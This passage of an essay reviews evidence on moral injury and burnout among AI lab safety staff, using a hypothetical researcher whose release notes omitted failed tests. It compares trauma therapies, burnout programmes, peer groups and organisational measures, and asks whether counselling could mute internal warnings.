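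| 3–4 | Questions beliefs that may be distorted, and looks at how self-destructive behaviour reinforces them | Useful if she blames herself for the whole launch |
| 5 | Stops disputing guilt that is accurate and begins to accept it | Useful for the release notes |
| 6–9 | Defines forgiveness, writes to the person killed or harmed, and plans amends | Difficult, because the feared victims are still alive and she will work on another release in the autumn |
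| 10 | Plans how to continue without the therapist | Depends on whether she keeps the job |

The fifth session is important because ordinary cognitive therapy is designed to correct mistaken beliefs. A medic who thinks he should have saved a man with a fatal wound is probably mistaken, and a therapist can help him see this. But a soldier who shot a prisoner is right to feel guilty. Burkman and colleagues find that many veterans reject self-forgiveness at first because they think it means excusing what they did. The therapist asks what each of them would need to do before forgiveness made sense, rather than insisting on a definition.

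The letters help veterans partly because the war is over. Mara could write an honest letter to the people who relied on her release notes, but if she leaves out another failed test in the autumn, she will need to write the same letter again. Williamson and colleagues advise treating moral injury after the harm has stopped, if possible. They point out that people who are still in a harmful situation may depend on avoidance and suppression to get through it. If therapy removes those defences, the patient returns to the same workplace without them.

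Mara has an advantage over most of these veterans because she could correct the notes, while they usually write to people who are dead or whom they cannot trace. Present-centred therapy may also suit her better than it suited them, because it deals with current problems, such as how to raise the failed tests with her manager again. Veterans who received it improved in both trials, but neither trial had an untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the therapy.

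The closest trial to her situation is *Group early intervention eye movement desensitization and reprocessing therapy*, which treated emergency and other frontline workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In this therapy, patients recall a distressing memory while doing something that divides their attention, such as moving their eyes from side to side. The trial delivered the therapy in four two-hour video sessions within a week, and 85 people completed the study. But the trial measured moral injury with the Moral Injury Events Scale, which mixes events with feelings about them. A therapy cannot change what people witnessed, so a change in the total score is hard to interpret.

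### Changing the worker or changing the work

Programmes against burnout either teach people to cope, for example through mindfulness courses, or change the work itself, through lighter workloads, different schedules or more say in decisions. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches across 20 controlled studies of 1,550 physicians. It found small reductions in burnout overall and the strongest evidence for changes to the organisation. These reduced burnout by 0.45 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.18 for programmes aimed at individuals. The average physician would end up less burnt out than about 67% of an untreated group after an organisational change, and 57% after an individual programme.

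Newer research on doctors does not clearly support that ranking. *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* (Kiratipaisarl, Surawattanasakul and Sirikul, 2024) pooled 33 studies of 2,536 doctors in training. Individual programmes reduced exhaustion by 0.25 standard deviations, while organisational ones had no significant effect. But only eight studies tested organisational changes, six of them to working hours, so the review could have missed a real benefit. Many of the studies of individual programmes only compared the same doctors before and after, and some had high dropout rates.

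*Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers*, a more recent review, found only ten organisational studies, and the most rigorous showed no benefit. Research on a wider range of workplaces is more encouraging. *An urgent call to address work-related psychosocial hazards and improve worker well-being* cites a 2023 overview of 957 studies, which found strong evidence for changing working hours and moderate evidence for giving people more influence over their tasks.

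An AI lab could reasonably try shorter hours and coping courses together, since both can help with exhaustion and neither is clearly better. But we can learn very little from these programmes about moral conflict. A day off after a night shift helps a tired doctor, whereas Mara would come back from a day off to the same broken promise.

### Help for people working on AI safety

Rethink Wellbeing, a mental health organisation, runs peer-guided groups in which participants work through cognitive behavioural exercises. Most participants have been effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. A grant lets the organisation offer free places. In 2026 it planned to make AI safety one of its highest priorities for a round of groups in November.

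Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation's programme could add 4 to 8 productive hours to a person's week. The figure comes from earlier groups of effective altruists and similar people, not specifically from AI safety researchers. The operations lead did not mention a comparison group or explain how the hours were counted. People tend to join such a group when they feel especially bad, so some would have become more productive without it.

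The claimed gain is also surprisingly large, at 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week. The whole field loses only 6% to 7%, or about two and a half hours, to mental health problems, according to the rough AI-generated estimate. Both figures could be right if the people who join are much worse affected than average. Even then, extra hours are an odd measure of recovery, because these people's most common complaint is that they cannot stop working.

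People who prefer individual help can look for a therapist or coach who knows the field. One directory for effective altruists lists about 80 providers, but demand seems low. A coach with nearly five years of practice reported about a dozen inquiries from this community outside its conferences, and had formally coached fewer than half of those people. But someone who had searched for a therapist said the existing lists were not very helpful and suggested a vetted network of clinicians who have AI safety clients. The main problem may therefore be matching people with the right help rather than a shortage of practitioners.

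A client whose therapist knows the field doesn't have to spend the first few sessions explaining what a frontier model is. But a therapist from the same small community may share its beliefs too readily to notice when a client is exaggerating, and may know the client's manager. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent lab staff from describing their work, even to a therapist who would understand it.

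Peer support can take a more practical form. In the same forum discussion, someone from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people with similar jobs in different organisations worked on shared technical problems. The meetings weren't intended as emotional support, but this person felt less alone with the problems afterwards. Steentjes and Roberts recommend more explicit support for climate professionals, such as "climate cafés", where people talk about their feelings without being judged or expected to act. Mara, who no longer talks to her friends about work, might find a technical meeting easier to join.

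### When the client has good evidence

In a standard exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, the client weighs the evidence for and against a fear. For example, a client may fear that a friend who has not answered a message no longer likes them. When the therapist asks for the evidence, the client remembers that the friend is often busy, and the fear shrinks.

Greenberg told Rodriguez that this exercise is "really unhelpful" for people who fear a global catastrophe, because they have usually studied the evidence already and found it alarming. If a therapist tried it with Mara, Mara could mention the failed tests, the published forecasts and the warnings from senior people at the labs. She might go home just as frightened, and convinced that the therapist had not understood her.

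Greenberg proposes asking whether the fear is useful, however large the danger is. He asks people where they would set a dial that controlled how much fear they felt. Rodriguez, who had felt that great fear was the only proportionate response, realised she would turn hers down a lot, though not to zero. Greenberg reasons that fear prepares people for a short burst of drastic action, while work on AI safety takes years. He compares this work to training for the Olympics, where even an athlete who cares only about winning has to rest.

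He also recommends acceptance, by which he means no longer mentally fighting the facts. His example is a patient with a disease that will probably be fatal, who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. For people who drive themselves with guilt, he suggests first trying other motives on small tasks, such as working with a friend or promising themselves a reward. He admits that harsh self-criticism often produces results, which is why people are afraid to give it up.

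A therapist who works with people on existential risk taught related exercises at a London workshop in 2024. Participants practised replacing a goal of avoiding something, such as embarrassing themselves, with something they wanted to achieve. They also imagined describing a work problem to a kind and wise listener, much as veterans do in adaptive disclosure. In another exercise, they listed early signs of overwork to check every week or month.

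All these methods leave the client's estimate of the danger unchallenged, just as Burkman and colleagues stop disputing guilt once it seems accurate. This is sensible because a therapist has no special knowledge of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But never examining the client's reasoning would be a mistake. Depression can make any future look hopeless, and some beliefs that accompany the fear are easy to test. If Mara thinks that people may die because she took Sunday off, a therapist can question this without having an opinion about AI. Greenberg himself tells people who are certain of doom that they are overconfident.

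His advice draws on established therapies, and some people in his survey said their anxiety eased once they began concrete work on the problem. But nobody appears to have compared these methods with the standard exercise in people who fear a catastrophe, so the case for them rests on clinical experience and common sense.

### Changing what the organisation does

Therapy cannot give Mara the six weeks she asked for. Addressing the moral conflict would require changing who makes such decisions or what happens to people who object to them.

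The best available evidence comes from hospitals. *Moral injury in healthcare workers* (Croak, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had a lower risk of moral injury in organisations where, among other things, they could raise concerns without retaliation and had forums for discussing them with leaders. The risk was higher where staff had little control over their duties and where managers put targets before ethics. Most of the studies it reviews questioned people only once, but one found that staff in less supportive workplaces had higher moral injury scores three months later.

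| Measure | State of the evidence | A possible drawback at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| The right to decline a project | A proposal, with indirect support from the findings on control over one's duties | The most worried people leave the riskiest projects to colleagues who worry less |
| A real say over releases | A proposal, with the same indirect support | Someone with a veto may blame herself more if she fails to use it |
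| Keeping commitments | Betrayal is a common source of distress, but nobody has tested a remedy | Leaders may avoid the problem by promising less |
| Protected channels for objections | Associated with less moral injury in hospitals, as part of a wider set of good practices | Staff lose trust if nobody acts on what they report |
| Rotation between tasks | A proposal, mainly for people who test disturbing material | The team loses experience |
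| Leave and shorter hours | Some good evidence on burnout, none on moral conflict | The disputed decision stays the same |

A right to decline could have spared Mara from writing the release notes, but the lab would probably have asked someone else. Such a right protects a person's conscience without necessarily making the product safer. A more ambitious measure is to give researchers a say over releases. For example, a lab could let its testers delay any launch by six weeks unless the chief executive overruled them in writing. The testers might still be overruled, but they would know who had made the decision and why. Williamson and colleagues describe similar advice to hospitals during the pandemic, which was to make difficult decisions in teams and record them, so that no junior doctor bore responsibility for one alone.

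They also warn that an organisation can make things worse by announcing that it has learned from an event and then failing to carry out its own recommendations, because staff may see this as another betrayal. A modest promise that leaders keep may therefore do less damage than an ambitious one that they rewrite under pressure. This inference is plausible but untested, and a lab that promises very little is also harder for outsiders to hold to account.

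Some of the easiest measures have the least evidence behind them. Williamson and colleagues cite a study in which ethics training that included discussion of real dilemmas did not significantly reduce moral distress. *Reflective practice to reduce moral injury in healthcare workers* reviewed 12 studies of sessions in which staff reflected on their work together. Participants often valued the sessions, but 11 of the studies had no control group, and the one that did was small and found no significant benefit. An ethics workshop would be a particularly poor response to moral distress in Jameton's sense, such as Mara's, because she already knows what she thinks is right.

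### Can treatment silence a warning?

Joseph Rotblat is the one scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. Suppose the army had offered him counselling in the autumn of 1944, when he was unhappy at Los Alamos. A kind and competent therapist might have helped him sleep better, worry less about what Groves had said at dinner, and stay until the end of the war. By the usual clinical measures, the treatment would have been a success, even though it kept him in work that he in fact left on moral grounds.

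Critics of treating this kind of distress fear that something similar could happen at AI labs. If Mara is upset because her employer is doing something dangerous, the employer's conduct is the problem, and therapy might only make it easier for her to put up with that conduct. This risk is greatest when the lab pays for the therapist and counts a return to normal work as recovery. A programme that teaches a whole safety team to stay calm could weaken the objections of the people best placed to make them.

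Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In experiments published in 2022, Andrew Hafenbrack and two colleagues found that a short breathing meditation made people feel less guilty about having wronged someone and less inclined to make up for it. People who meditated on goodwill towards others were more willing to make amends than those who did the breathing exercise. The experiments show that relieving guilt can reduce the urge to repair the harm, and that the type of treatment matters. But the exercises were brief and the wrongs mostly ordinary, so the results can't show what months of therapy would do to a researcher's willingness to object.

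The usual reply is that exhausted people don't object effectively or work well. Griffin and colleagues write that moral distress can be useful when it moves people to make amends or speak up for others, but that severe distress can be lasting and disabling. Someone as withdrawn as the people in their severe group would probably not organise a petition or write 25 pages of proposals for the head of the lab. Burnt-out employees also tend to keep their concerns to themselves.

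Therapies designed for moral injury are also less open to the objection than general stress management, because they direct people towards repair. Burkman and colleagues reported that veterans who received the treatment in the first small trial of Impact of Killing became more likely to confide in people they loved. Several apologised to former partners or got back in touch with adult children after years of estrangement. If Mara's therapist followed the same principles, making amends could mean telling her manager that she would not write notes that left out a failed test again.

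The reply is convincing about severe distress, but less so about mild distress. Treatment is unlikely to make a researcher who cannot sleep or concentrate a less effective critic. But if a researcher is merely uncomfortable, and her discomfort makes her ask awkward questions at every launch meeting, the lab may be wrong to try to soothe her. A therapist can reduce this risk by asking at the start what the client would want to do about the problem if she felt better, and returning to her answer later. If Mara says she would fight for the tests, and six months later she is sleeping well but has stopped mentioning them, she and the therapist should find out why.

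Therapy could also hide a warning without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 12 people at Mara's lab each see a therapist about the March launch. The therapists rightly keep what they hear confidential, so the lab's leaders learn only that the counselling budget has gone up. The 12 may never find out about one another. The lab would need a separate way for staff to report the problem, and each therapist would have to make sure the client knew it existed.
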